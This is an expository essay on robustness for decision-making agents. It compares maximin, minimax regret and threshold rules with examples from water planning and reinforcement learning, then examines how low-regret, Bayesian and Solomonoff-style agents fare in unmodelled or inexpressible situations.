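A bound on regret limits how far an agent falls short of the best policy, but it doesn't limit how badly the agent can perform. If an agent's regret is at most 10 in every environment, it earns at least 90 where the best policy earns 100, but it may earn nothing where the best policy earns 10. Someone who designs dams or surgical robots may care most about the environment where the agent earns nothing. On this view, a system is robust if its worst result is good enough, or if it meets a specified requirement.

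Low regret can guarantee a level of performance when combined with a lower bound on what the best policy earns. If the best policy earns at least v in every environment and the agent's regret never exceeds r, the agent earns at least v − r. But designers often don't know v, and the guarantee is useless when v is small.

### Maximin

The statistician Abraham Wald studied the simplest rule of this sort in 1950. According to Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, Wald's motive was concern about how to specify prior probabilities. The rule, maximin, picks the policy whose lowest value over a set of environments E is highest:

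choose π to maximise min_{e ∈ E} V^π_e(T),

where V^π_e(T) is the value of π in environment e over T steps. (Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents that can describe their environment only in part, builds on the same rule.)

Policy A from the earlier table yields 10 or 2, and policy B always yields 5, so maximin picks B and minimax regret picks A. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse the two rules, although they agree only in special cases. They agree, for example, when the best achievable value is the same in every environment. Each policy's regret is then a fixed number minus its value, so the policy with the highest minimum value also has the smallest maximum regret.

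A designer who picks B knows that the agent will earn at least 5, however likely each environment is. The designer also doesn't have to know what the best policy would have earned, which is a practical advantage because the usual estimates of regret are so poor.

### Required levels

Many requirements don't call for the best possible worst case. A city needs enough water, and a large surplus is of little use to it. The economist Herbert Simon pointed out in the 1950s that people often look for an option that meets their requirements, not for the best one, and rules of this kind go by his word for it, satisficing. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, compare measures of robustness for environmental planning, and one of them, Starr's domain criterion, is a threshold rule. For a required level r and a list of n environments, it gives a policy the score

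(number of environments in which V^π_e(T) ≥ r) / n.

If r is 5, B meets the requirement in both environments and A in only one. If r is 6, A still meets it in one and B in none. Raising r by one point reverses the ranking of A and B, and this sensitivity is the main criticism of the rule. McPhail and colleagues say that the rule can range from risk-tolerant to extremely risk-averse, depending on the threshold. The score also treats a near miss and a disaster alike, and counting every environment once is close to assuming they are all equally likely. The choice of r is less of a problem when an external constraint sets it, such as a fixed budget or a legal limit.

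Info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, starts from a best estimate of the environment, ẽ, and asks how wrong that estimate could be before the policy fell below the requirement. Let U(α) be the set of environments within a distance α of ẽ. The robustness of π is then

α̂(π, r) = the largest α for which min_{e ∈ U(α)} V^π_e(T) ≥ r,

and the rule picks the policy with the largest α̂. The formula contains Wald's minimum, taken over a region that grows until the policy fails. Ben-Haim's lecture notes, *Paradox of Choice* (2018), use the example of a student with offers from several good universities. The student could try to guess which will turn out best, or could ask which would still be satisfactory if the present estimates were badly off.

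The trouble is that α̂ depends only on the failure nearest to the estimate. Suppose a water company expects 100 units of rain. Plan P fails only between 75 and 80 units, because an emergency pipeline opens when rainfall drops below 75. Plan Q fails at anything below 78. The nearest failure is 20 units away for P and 22 for Q, so Q ranks higher under info-gap theory. Yet if rainfall is 50, Q fails but P still works.

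McPhail and colleagues exclude info-gap from their comparison for this reason. They consider it unsuited to *deep uncertainty*, in which the people involved don't know or can't agree on how a system works or what will affect it in future. They add that it assumes uncertainty grows at the same rate for every factor. Sniedovich (2022), a critic of info-gap theory, complains that researchers on deep uncertainty mishandle both Wald's rule and the "radius of stability", the general idea behind info-gap. An engineer who has a good estimate and worries about small errors in it has less reason to object to a local measure.

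### An option that nobody chooses

Rules that depend only on a policy's own payoffs have a further advantage over minimax regret. In the earlier example, adding a third policy changed the choice between A and B under minimax regret. That policy could earn 11, more than any other, but a much poorer policy can have the same effect. Suppose that C earns 0 in environment 1 and 9 in environment 2.

| | Pays in environment 1 | Pays in environment 2 | Lowest payoff | Largest regret without C | Largest regret with C |
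|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Policy B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Policy C | 0 | 9 | 0 | – | 10 |

C has the lowest minimum payoff of the three and the lowest average, at 4.5 compared with 6 for A and 5 for B. Adding C still makes minimax regret switch from A to B, because A's shortfall from the best payoff in environment 2 rises from 3 to 7. Maximin picks B with or without C.

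The example considers only unmixed choices. An agent that can randomise would sometimes choose C under either rule. Following A with probability 10/17 and C otherwise keeps expected regret to about 4.1 in both environments, and following A with probability 9/17 and C otherwise guarantees an expected payoff of about 5.3.

In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret on the grounds that an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others. Decision theorists call this principle the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review of decision rules, agrees with Chernoff that there are convincing arguments for rejecting minimax regret. Because minimax regret violates the principle, a regret minimiser has no fixed ranking of its options. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives the example of a player, Ida,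 who is indifferent between three of her four actions but, once one of the three is removed, prefers one of the remaining two to the other. Whoever controls the list of options could therefore steer such a player's choice without changing the payoff of any option.

Manski replies that Chernoff gave no argument beyond stating how he felt a reasonable rule should behave. Manski thinks violating the principle matters only if it makes people worse off.

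Other defenders point out that the violation has limits. The economist Jörg Stoye found weaker conditions that minimax regret does satisfy. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) explains one of them: if, in every scenario, some existing option is at least as good as a new one, adding the new option can't change the decision unless it is itself chosen. C can change the decision only because it is the best policy in environment 2. *Maximin Safety* (2015) concludes that minimax regret is immune to the decoy effect, in which shoppers start to favour a product once the shop displays a plainly inferior version of it. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses the same weaker condition in its axioms for a minimax regret rule. Even so, the 2022 paper acknowledges that violations of the original principle are very widespread.

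How much Chernoff's objection matters for an agent depends on the comparison policy. If regret compares the agent with the best of all possible policies, no one can add an option, because every policy is already included. Planners usually measure regret against the best plan on a list, and the objection matters more for them because the contents of the list depend partly on who happened to draw it up.

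### Hopeless environments and needless timidity

Maximin has a similar weakness, but with environments instead of options. If we add a third environment in which every policy earns 0, the lowest payoff of both A and B becomes 0. Maximin then can't distinguish them, although nothing has changed in the environments where the choice matters, and their largest regrets stay the same.

Puppe and Schlag (2006) say a central objection to maximin is that it focuses on the worst state however low the payoffs there are. They show that ignoring the bad states is consistent with the axioms for maximin that the mathematician John Milnor published in 1954, provided payoffs in those states are always lower than in all other states. A designer could then discard the third environment and pick B again. This approach doesn't help when the payoffs overlap, for example when a very good policy earns more in the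 bad environment than a careless one earns elsewhere.

Leonard Savage, who introduced minimax regret, objected to Wald's maximin rule for a different reason. In a passage that the econometrics research centre cemmap quotes, he called the rule "ultra-pessimistic" and warned that in some cases no amount of evidence would move someone who followed it. Suppose a standard treatment cures half of all patients, and doctors try a new treatment with an unknown cure rate on ten people. A doctor who always uses the standard treatment is sure of a cure rate of one half. Any rule that adopts the new treatment after some trial results could, by bad luck, adopt it when it is worse, so the rule's lowest expected cure rate is below one half. A doctor who follows maximin therefore keeps the standard treatment even if all ten patients recover.

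Minimax regret gives a much more sensible answer here, which is to adopt the new treatment if more than five of the ten patients recover and toss a coin if exactly five do. This rule has an expected regret of at most about 3 percentage points, whatever the true cure rate. Never adopting the treatment has a regret of 50 percentage points if the treatment always works. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves that maximin also means keeping the status quo, whatever the data, in problems where even unlimited data would not settle which treatment is better.

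A defender of maximin could use the trial's results to shrink the set of environments, dropping cure rates that would make those results very unlikely. Maximin would then choose the new treatment after ten recoveries. That seems a good answer, but the decision then depends largely on how unlikely the results must be under a cure rate before the designer drops it.

### Comparisons in water planning

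Water planners have tested how often these disagreements change a decision. In three cases, McPhail and colleagues ranked the options by several measures of robustness. For any two measures, they then counted the pairs of options that both measures ranked in the same order. The table gives their results for maximin and minimax regret.

| Case | What the planners wanted | Possible futures | Options | Pairs ranked alike |
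|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Adelaide, Australia | Reliable water supply | 125 | 72 | 46% |
| Lake Como, Italy | Flood prevention | 28 | 19 | 98% |
| Lake Como, Italy | Water for irrigation | 28 | 19 | 90% |
| Waas, a hypothetical Dutch river | Low flood damage | 3,000 | 11 | 98% |
| Waas, a hypothetical Dutch river | Few casualties | 3,000 | 11 | 89% |

The low figure for Adelaide is an example of the hopeless-environment problem. Reliability meant the share of years in which supply met demand, and many options had a reliability of zero in their worst future, so maximin ranked them as equal. Minimax regret still distinguished them, and it agreed with a ranking by average reliability on 95 per cent of pairs, compared with only 41 per cent for maximin.

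In the other two cases, the choice between maximin and regret made little difference to the rankings. McPhail and colleagues explain that if one option does better than another in every future, the measure hardly matters. Two measures that agree on nine pairs in ten can still rank different options first, and the top option is the one a planner has to build. McPhail and colleagues advise choosing the measure to suit the problem. A threshold suits a hard constraint, such as a city that must not run out of water, while regret suits planners who worry about paying for infrastructure that turns out unnecessary.

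Herman, Reed and colleagues (2015), in *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?*, found larger practical differences in the Research Triangle region of North Carolina. The utilities there had to decide when to restrict water use, when to transfer water to one another, and how much revenue to put into savings and insurance. The plans differed substantially depending on the methods chosen, including the definition of robustness.

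*Problem framing challenges for water systems planning under change* (Reed and Herman, 2016), a set of slides on this work, lists what the utilities had asked for: reliability above 99 per cent, restrictions less than 20 per cent of the time, and a worst-case cost below 5 per cent. Only a threshold measure that combined several requirements selected a plan that met all three. The test favoured this measure, because both were based on whether a plan meets requirements. Still, the result shows that a plan can look robust by another common measure and fail to meet its users' requirements.

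### Cooperation with unfamiliar partners

In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) trained agents for each kind of guarantee and compared them. The agents had to cooperate with partners they had never met, and each combination of partners counted as an environment. One training method gave more weight to the combinations with which the agent earned the least, and another to those with which it had the most regret. A third method weighted all combinations equally.

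The first task was three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 4 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. The training partners followed nine simple strategies, such as always defecting or copying the other player's last move. The test partners were 512 random variations on these strategies. The second task was a cooking game in which two players prepare and deliver soup without getting in each other's way. The table gives results with unfamiliar partners, which for cooking come from Melting Pot, a public set of tests.

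| What training aimed at | Dilemma: lowest reward | Dilemma: largest regret | Cooking: lowest reward | Cooking: largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-case reward | 3.00 | 9.00 | 225 | 118 |
| Lowest worst-case regret | 2.78 | 4.35 | 149 | 187 |
| Best average over partners | 2.48 | 5.63 | 106 | 228 |

In the dilemma, the agent trained for worst-case reward had the highest minimum reward, and the agent trained on regret had the lowest worst-case regret. The first agent mostly defected. Its worst training partner always defected, so training concentrated on that partner, and the agent never learned how to play with a partner willing to cooperate. Villin and colleagues suggest that another policy could get the same worst-case reward with lower worst-case regret.

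That can't be right if the agent might also meet a copy of itself, which their definition of an environment allows. An agent can be sure of earning 3 against a partner that always defects only if it defects in the first round and keeps defecting for as long as its partner does. Two copies of such an agent will defect throughout and earn 3 each, when they could have earned 12 each by cooperating. Their regret is therefore 9, as in the table. So a guaranteed reward of 3 rules out low regret in this game. The agent trained on regret had a slightly lower minimum reward but a much lower maximum regret. Even so, the timid agent had the highest average reward with the test partners, 8.34 compared with 8.07 for the agent trained for the best average and 7.96 for the one trained on regret.

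In the cooking game, training for worst-case reward gave the better result on both measures in the public tests. On the researchers' own test partners, the agents trained on regret had slightly lower worst-case regret, 248 against 266, but with only three training runs per method the difference was well within the margin of error. One explanation from Villin and colleagues is that their regret figures were too rough. To compute regret, they had to train a separate agent to estimate the best possible score with each set of partners, which took a lot of computation and was imprecise. Training for worst-case reward needs no such estimate. The cooking partners were also reasonable enough that the agents could always earn some reward, so the tests had no hopeless environments, which the researchers recognise as the main danger of training for worst-case reward.

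They also prove how much of each guarantee carries over to new partners. If each new partner's behaviour is within a distance ε of some training partner's, the worst-case reward falls by less than εT²ρ/2, where ρ is the largest reward possible in one step. The bound on the increase in regret is twice as large, because the best achievable reward can change as well as the agent's own. In the dilemma, ε was 0.5, T was 3 and ρ was 5, so the bound on the fall in reward was 11.25, while the guaranteed reward was only 3. The theorem therefore guaranteed nothing about the reward with new partners, although the minimum didn't fall at all in the test.

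### Caution learned from many models

Between the single worst case and the average there is room for compromise. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, optimise against the worst few of many possibilities, which their agent generates from its own experience. They first train a large number of neural networks to predict rewards in familiar situations. The networks start from different random settings, so they tend to agree about familiar situations and disagree about strange ones. The method then repeatedly samples N of these networks and improves the policy against the average of the k that predict the lowest reward for it. With k = 1 and a large N this is close to maximin, and with k = N it is ordinary averaging. (The algorithm that improves the policy works by minimising a form of regret, but what it optimises is reward in the bad cases.)

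In the first task, the agent saw images of handwritten digits and earned a reward of 1 for naming the digit and 0 for a mistake. It could also ask for help, which always earned 0.25. The researchers then showed it pictures of clothing and letters. With k = 1 and N = 20, it asked for help with 89 per cent of the clothing images and 68 per cent of the letters, and most of the letters it tried to name looked like digits, such as *o* and *s*. Agents that relied on a single network asked for help with about 2 per cent of the clothing images and 1 per cent of the letters. The caution did little harm on familiar digits, where every agent was at least 96.9 per cent accurate and the most cautious ones asked for help less than 2 per cent of the time.

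These figures come from choosing a policy for one image at a time. When the same method chose a policy for all the clothing images together, that policy asked for help with only 29 per cent of them. A network that is pessimistic about one boot may be optimistic about the next shirt, so the worst network for the whole collection is less extreme than the worst for each image. An agent's caution therefore depends on whether "worst case" means the worst for each decision or for a whole set of decisions.

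Two harder versions had less obvious safe choices. In one, naming a higher digit brought a larger reward if correct and a larger penalty if wrong, and the cautious agents shifted towards low digits when they saw unfamiliar images. In the other, help was sometimes unavailable, and asking for it then carried a penalty. The cautious agents asked often when help was available and never when it was not.

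Agents need enough training to learn what is safe. In a version of the first task with slightly noisy rewards, agents trained on 1 per cent of the digit images did not become more cautious as k fell, because their networks had not learned that asking for help always gives about the same reward. Agents trained on 10 per cent of the images did become more cautious. Because Mohammedalamen and colleagues defined no rewards for unfamiliar situations, they judged the agents by whether their behaviour looked cautious. Their experiments therefore don't establish a guaranteed level of reward in those situations.

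The last task was a simple driving game in which obstacles appeared only beside the road during training and on the road afterwards. Agents that averaged over all the networks almost always drove at full speed, as they had in training. The more cautious agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, at lower speeds. They slowed down because some of the networks had generalised from collisions beside the road to collisions on it. If every network had predicted that obstacles on the road were harmless, optimising against the most pessimistic network would not have slowed the car down.

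## The view that robustness means coping with situations nobody listed

The guarantees considered so far, on regret or on reward, all hold over a specified set of environments. Many people who want robust agents worry about what the set leaves out. A deployed agent will meet situations its designers never thought of, and on this view it is robust only if it copes with those too. A regret bound over a set of environments can't establish this, because it doesn't limit the agent's losses outside that set.

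Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, argue that the gap is unavoidable. An agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world, so it can't hold an exact model of it, let alone a model of every way the world might be. A complete model would also have to include the agent itself. The true environment is therefore missing from the agent's hypothesis class, and the agent has to be able to think of new possibilities as it goes along.

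### Untested, unmodelled and inexpressible situations

People call a situation "unforeseen" for different reasons, and low regret helps with some of them much more than others.

A situation may be *untested*. Suppose a bird's three levers release seeds with probabilities 0.62, 0.41 and 0.17, and nobody has tried the bird on those numbers. The situation still belongs to the set of all three-lever problems with fixed probabilities, so a regret bound proved for that set applies to it. Low regret is therefore good evidence that the bird will cope with untested situations, provided that someone has proved the bound for the whole set and not just measured regret on a sample.

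A situation is *unmodelled* if it lies outside the agent's hypothesis class. Suppose the levers release seeds in rotation, each on every third step. The bird can see the seeds and pull the levers, but if all its hypotheses involve fixed probabilities, none of them describes this pattern. Learning theorists call such an environment unrealisable.

A situation is *inexpressible* if it involves a state or action that the agent cannot represent. For example, the cage might have a hatch full of seeds at the back that the bird doesn't know it can push.

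### A policy that fails on an alternating pattern

An agent can have low regret over a broad class of environments and still do badly outside it, as a small example shows.

At each step, the agent chooses between a good action, which earns 1, and a bad action, which earns 0. It then observes a 0 or a 1 that doesn't affect its reward. The hypothesis class consists of bandits, so the probability of each observation depends only on the action just taken. Suppose a policy starts with the bad action and keeps taking it as long as the observations run 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. After the first break in the pattern, it takes the good action forever.

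The regret of this policy is the number of steps on which it takes the bad action. If the observations are independent fair coin flips, the policy is certain to act badly at step 1, has a chance of 1/2 of doing so at step 2, 1/4 at step 3, and so on. The expected number of bad steps is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2.

The results are similar for other bandits. If the bad action produces a 0 with probability q, the expected number of bad steps is (1 + q)/(1 − q + q²), which never exceeds about 2.2. The policy's worst-case regret over all bandits is therefore about 2.2, whether the horizon is a thousand steps or a billion, which is far less than sublinear regret would allow.

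In an environment where the observations alternate without a break, the policy takes the bad action on all 1,000 steps and earns nothing, although always taking the good action would have earned 1,000. Such an environment is ordinary, since day and night also alternate.

The same failure can occur when the pattern is imperfect. Another policy could take the bad action whenever, after n observations, the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by at most √n and at most √n neighbouring pairs are equal. After 1,000 observations, that allows up to 31 breaks in the alternation. In bandits where the observations are independent and random and the agent's actions don't affect them, the observations are very unlikely to fit this pattern for long, so regret is still low.

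The example shows that an agent can have low regret inside its class without behaving sensibly outside it. Probably nobody would build such an agent, and training would be unlikely to produce one, but the counterexample holds however strange the policy is. Concluding that a low-regret agent will behave sensibly outside its class therefore requires a further premise, perhaps about how the agent was trained or how simple its policy is.

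The simplicity of the failure pattern also matters. If the policy failed only on some arbitrary string of 1,000 digits, the risk would be small, because the world is as unlikely to produce that string as the agent's hypotheses imply. A fair coin is just as unlikely to produce 1,000 alternating digits, but many real processes alternate. A failure pattern is dangerous when it is common in the world but improbable under every hypothesis in the class.

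Thompson sampling's performance degrades gradually when the prior is only slightly wrong. The method draws a hypothesis at random according to the agent's current beliefs and acts as if it were true. In *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues prove that a wrong prior changes its expected reward over H steps by at most about H²ε, where ε measures how far the prior is from the right one on a scale from 0 to 1. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is informative only if ε is below about 1/H, which is 0.001 for a run of 1,000 steps. A prior over bandits gives the alternating environment zero probability, so in that case ε is 1 and the bound is useless.

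### A broader class and another pattern

One natural remedy is to enlarge the class to include every environment with finitely many hidden states in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. The alternating environment then belongs to the class, because a machine with two states can produce 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. A policy that fails there has linear regret in one of its own hypotheses, so it cannot satisfy a sublinear regret guarantee over the class.

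The designer still has the same problem with environments outside the enlarged class. Suppose an environment shows a 1 at step n if n is square-free, meaning that no square number above 1 divides it, and a 0 otherwise. The sequence begins 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. It is easy to describe, but no machine with finitely many states can generate it. Now suppose a policy takes the bad action for as long as the observations match this sequence, and acts perfectly once they differ. They eventually differ in every environment of the enlarged class, so the policy's average regret goes to zero in each of them, but it acts badly for ever in the square-free environment.

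(A machine with 1,000 states can copy the first 1,000 terms, so the policy's regret can be large in the bigger machines. Sublinear regret allows this, since it concerns only the long run.)

The designer could add the square-free environment to the class, and then the next pattern somebody thinks of. Each addition removes one failure, but an agent of limited size can't cover every environment this way. Infra-Bayesianism is a different approach that uses hypotheses describing only some regularities of an environment.

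### Bayes-optimal agents and false promises

Low regret is a fairly loose requirement, and a stricter one, such as Bayes optimality, might exclude these odd policies. A Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected reward given the agent's prior. The case for Bayesian methods is strong when the process generating the data belongs to the class. *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors* shows that a statistician who wants good predictions then need only find the right prior, however large the class is.

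Bayes-optimality sometimes helps even when the true environment is outside the agent's hypothesis class. Suppose that the agent's actions don't influence its observations under any of its hypotheses, and that at least one hypothesis gives every finite sequence of observations a positive probability. A Bayes-optimal agent will then never take an action if another action would earn more whatever the observation turns out to be, so the alternating and square-free failures both disappear. If it did take such an action after some history, switching to the better action there would raise its expected reward, because that history has a positive probability.

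This argument fails once the agent thinks its actions might affect what it observes. Suppose that the bad action still carries a loss of 1, but each observation of a 1 now carries a loss of 10. In fact, the agent's actions don't affect its observations, so it should always take the good action. It experiments and finds no connection between its actions and its observations. Then it notices that the 0s and 1s spell out a repeated message in Morse code. The message says that the agent's actions have made no difference so far, but that if it takes the bad action until step 1,000, it will see only 0s for the next 1,000 steps.

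The agent complies, but the reward doesn't come. It then receives a new message with an apology and the same offer for step 10,000. When that reward doesn't come either, it receives another offer for step 100,000.

Whether the agent keeps falling for this depends on its prior. Suppose that for every n, the prior gives a fairly high probability to the hypothesis that the messages continue until step 10ⁿ and that the agent then gets its reward. Suppose also that every other hypothesis makes Morse code very unlikely. Each broken promise refutes one hypothesis, but when the next message arrives, the only likely explanation is that its promise is true.

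An impatient agent will eventually stop complying, but not soon enough. Say that a bad step at time t loses 1 unit of reward and has a half chance of bringing 10 at time 10t. With a discount factor γ, the loss is γᵗ and the expected gain is 5γ¹⁰ᵗ, so complying looks worthwhile as long as γ⁹ᵗ is above 1/5. If γ is 0.999, this lasts for about 179 steps. Those steps carry 16 per cent of the weight the agent gives to its whole future, and the share is the same for any γ close to 1. Making the agent more patient prolongs the mistake in proportion, so its average regret doesn't go to zero.

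None of the agent's hypotheses contains a trap, a situation from which good outcomes can no longer be recovered. In each hypothesis, consequences last for some fixed number of steps, which a patient enough agent can tolerate. The agent could achieve low regret in every environment it considers possible, but these don't include the one where promises keep turning out to be false.

### What universal induction can predict

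The Morse-code prior is contrived. A more even-handed prior would also include the hypothesis that the agent gets its reward for doing the opposite of what the message asks, and the two hypotheses might roughly cancel out. The best-known attempt at an even-handed prior is Solomonoff induction. It considers every possible computer program as a source of the data and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so short programs get the most weight. If a computable probability distribution generates the data, then with probability 1 the predictions of Solomonoff induction converge to the true probabilities.

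Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, ask what happens when no such distribution exists. In their main example, each even-numbered bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary and may follow no computable rule. In that case no program generates the whole sequence, so the true environment lies outside the class. They remark that any child would quickly spot the pattern in the even bits, but that experts had been unable to settle for six years whether Solomonoff induction does too.

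They prove that it does, for any computable pattern. Let f be a computable rule that takes the sequence so far and either predicts the next bit or abstains. If f predicts infinitely often and is always right when it does, the probability that Solomonoff induction assigns to the correct bit on those occasions converges to 1.

The proof bounds the total weight of the programs that output a string x and then get the next bit wrong. Because f is computable, one can run each program and cut off its output at the first disagreement with f. The wrong programs then behave like programs that print x and halt, so their total weight is at most on the order of 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x and halts. A theorem by Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky shows that, along any infinite sequence, this weight becomes negligible compared with the weight of all programs whose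 output begins with x. The probability of the wrong bit therefore goes to zero.

The result holds only for a normalised version of the method. Some programs halt or get stuck in a loop, so in the original version the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to less than 1, and the rest goes to the possibility that the sequence ends. Normalising rescales the two to add up to 1. Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence of repeated bits for which the original version's probability of the correct even bit does not converge to 1. This surprised them because the other results they knew of in the field did not depend on normalisation.

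This is an impressive reply to the counterexamples, because it shows that a predictor with a broad enough class and a sensible prior can learn a regularity even when it can't learn the rest of the environment. But the theorem covers only patterns without exceptions. If each even bit is 0 with probability 80 per cent, independently of everything else, nobody has shown that the predicted probability of a 0 settles at 80 per cent for every choice of odd bits, and Lattimore and colleagues list the general problem as open. They also give no rate of convergence, so the theorem doesn't limit the number of mistakes in the first thousand steps. And they suspect that the result fails for rules that sometimes give no prediction because their computation never finishes.

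An agent can also predict well and still act badly. The agent in the Morse-code example has to act on small probabilities of large rewards. If the deal in the message is ten steps worth 10 each for every step that costs 1, a patient agent will comply unless it is at least 99 per cent sure that the promise is false. Demski and Garrabrant make the general point about AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which chooses actions using Solomonoff's prior. Its predictions are never much worse than those of any computable predictor, whatever the world is like, but the known optimality results for its actions all assume that the true environment is in the class of environments it considers. They add that without this assumption, an agent's beliefs may oscillate for ever and its probabilities may be badly calibrated.

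Their deeper complaint is that AIXI copes with so much because it is vastly bigger than any environment it has to learn about, and no computer could run it. An agent that is part of its environment can't get its robustness that way.

### The lookup-table objection

The counterexamples so far involve policies that do well in the listed situations and badly in others. Lookup tables do this more systematically. A lookup table has a row for every history that can occur, and each row gives the action to take. For any finite set of environments and any finite horizon, one could fill in a table that does as well as the cleverest agent, with regret as low as one likes. But the table would give no action for a history that was missing from it.

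Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* describes the conjecture that a system that behaves like an agent probably also has the structure of one. Dovetail, a research group that studies the foundations of agency, provisionally takes that structure to have three parts: a model of the world, a way of searching for plans, and a representation of what the agent values. If good performance across many environments guaranteed this structure, one could learn something about a system's internals by watching its behavior. The lookup table seems to refute the conjecture, because it performs perfectly and has none of the three parts.

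One way to exclude tables is to limit the length of the policy's description, provided the limit still leaves room for a real agent. This works because tables are enormous. If every observation is a 0 or a 1, a table that covers 20 observations needs about two million rows, and one that covers 100 needs about 10³⁰. The other way is to keep adding environments. Any given table has a fixed number of rows, so the new environments will eventually produce histories that it doesn't cover, while a system that has learned something general may go on working.

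Under this second idea, robustness can be measured by how a policy's performance changes as the list of situations grows, rather than by how well it does on a fixed list.

### Measuring robustness by growth

Winter Cross, a mathematician who worked on the problem with Dovetail, made this precise and proved a theorem about it. The setting is a sequence of finite environments E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on, each contained in the next. An agent that starts in one of the smaller environments can't leave it for the newly added parts. Each environment comes with a finite set of goals, and later environments keep all the earlier goals. A goal together with a starting state is an initial condition. If Cₙ is the set of initial conditions in Eₙ, the performance of a policy π is

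Pₙ(π) = Σ Pr(π achieves the goal | c), summed over every c in Cₙ.

Performance here is a total rather than an average, so it never falls as the environments grow. One policy is more robust than another if its performance grows faster. At worst, performance eventually stops rising, and at best it grows as fast as the number of initial conditions.

For example, suppose the nth environment consists of n separate rooms. Room k has k doors in a row, and each goal is to open a particular door in a particular room, so the environment has n(n + 1)/2 goals. The agent starts at the first door of the room and can either open the door in front of it or step to the next one. With 1,000 rooms, a policy that always opens the door in front of it achieves 1,000 goals, one per room, while a policy that walks to the correct door achieves all 500,500.

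The proof takes a lookup table to be a finite list of inputs with an action for each, plus a default action for every other input. An input contains the history, the goal and the starting state. A finite table can therefore mention only finitely many initial conditions, say m of them. Now split the sum in two. The initial conditions that the table mentions contribute at most m, however large n becomes. For all the others, the table never applies, and the policy does exactly what it would do if it always took the default action d. So

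Pₙ(table) ≤ m + Pₙ(always d).

A lookup table that lists 1,000 initial conditions can achieve at most 2,000 of the 500,500 goals in the example. In the long run, its performance grows no faster than that of a policy that always does the same thing, and it stays constant if the table's default action achieves nothing. A policy whose performance outgrows that of every such constant policy therefore can't be a lookup table.

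To derive a fact about structure from this, Cross assumes that the policy is a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many internal states that reads its input one symbol at a time and moves between states as it goes. Each state has an action, and the machine takes the action of the state it stops in. Since the policy isn't a lookup table, at least two actions must each apply to infinitely many inputs. If only one did, it would be the default and the remaining inputs would form a finite table.

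A machine with finitely many states can respond to infinitely many inputs with the same action only if it goes round a loop on some of them. Each of the two actions therefore needs a loop, and Cross concludes that the machine must contain at least two. They needn't be wholly separate, since a machine that chooses between two actions based on whether its input has an odd or even number of symbols can use a single ring of two states for both.

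This tells us something about the inside of a policy from its behaviour alone, but very little. A machine that tracks whether a count is odd or even has the required loops but no model of the world, plans or values, and Cross acknowledges that the loops are far from what an agent would need. Stronger theorems about world models exist, but they rely on regret bounds.

A more serious problem for this view is that the growth measure still depends on a list. Somebody has to choose the sequence of environments and goals, and the ranking of policies can depend on the order. Suppose one policy achieves every red goal and no blue ones, while another does the reverse. If the nth step adds n red goals and one blue goal, then after 100 steps the first policy has achieved 5,050 goals and the second has achieved 100. If each step instead adds n blue goals and one red goal, the ranking is reversed, even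 though the policies are the same and both sequences eventually include every goal of both colours.

The measure is also more lenient than regret in one respect, because growth rates ignore constant factors. A policy that achieves one goal in a hundred has the same growth rate as one that achieves them all. If all the goals are achievable, the first policy's shortfall grows in proportion to the number of goals, and any regret-based measure would count it.

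The growth measure does make the list of environments infinite, so memorising it is no use. But there is still a limit to how new the environments can be, because the policy reads every goal and history in an alphabet fixed before the sequence begins and always chooses from the same actions.

### Actions the agent doesn't know it has

Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2014), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, study the inexpressible case. Their agent acts in a Markov decision process but initially knows only some of the states and actions. Unknown states cause little difficulty because the agent discovers them when it reaches them, but unknown actions are harder because it can't take an action it doesn't know exists. For example, a person new to a video game may not realise that the game responds to head movements. A robot with more than 20 joints can move in so many ways that its designers can program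 only a few useful sequences by hand.

An agent that doesn't suspect any actions are missing will just choose among those it knows. Halpern and colleagues study an agent that realises there may be more, and give it an action called *explore*, which leaves the state unchanged but may reveal a new action. Let D(j, t) be the probability that the tth attempt succeeds when the earlier ones have failed and j actions remain to be found. How D changes with t depends on the problem. Someone looking for the power button on a phone has fewer places left to check after each failure, so the probability rises. A mathematician looking for a proof has more and more reason to think that none exists, so it falls. With random testing, it stays constant.

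Their first example has a single state and two actions. The agent knows one action, which earns r₁ per step. It also knows that there is exactly one other action and that this action earns more, r₂. All it lacks is the action itself. Suppose that D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)², so the first attempt succeeds with probability 1/4, the second with 1/9 and the third with 1/16. The probability that t attempts all fail is

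(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9) … (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)),

which is 0.625 after three attempts and never falls to 1/2. However long the agent searches, it has a better than even chance of never finding the action. No algorithm can expect more than (r₁ + r₂)/2 per step.

In general, whether an agent can learn to act nearly optimally depends on whether the discovery probabilities add up to a finite number. If D(1, t) is always below 1 and its sum over all t is finite, then there is some gap from optimal performance that no algorithm can close in every environment compatible with what the agent knows. This holds even if the agent knows all the states, the number of actions, the highest possible reward, and everything about the actions it has already found. If the sum is infinite, an algorithm called URMAX learns to act nearly optimally with high probability, without being given the number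 of states or actions.

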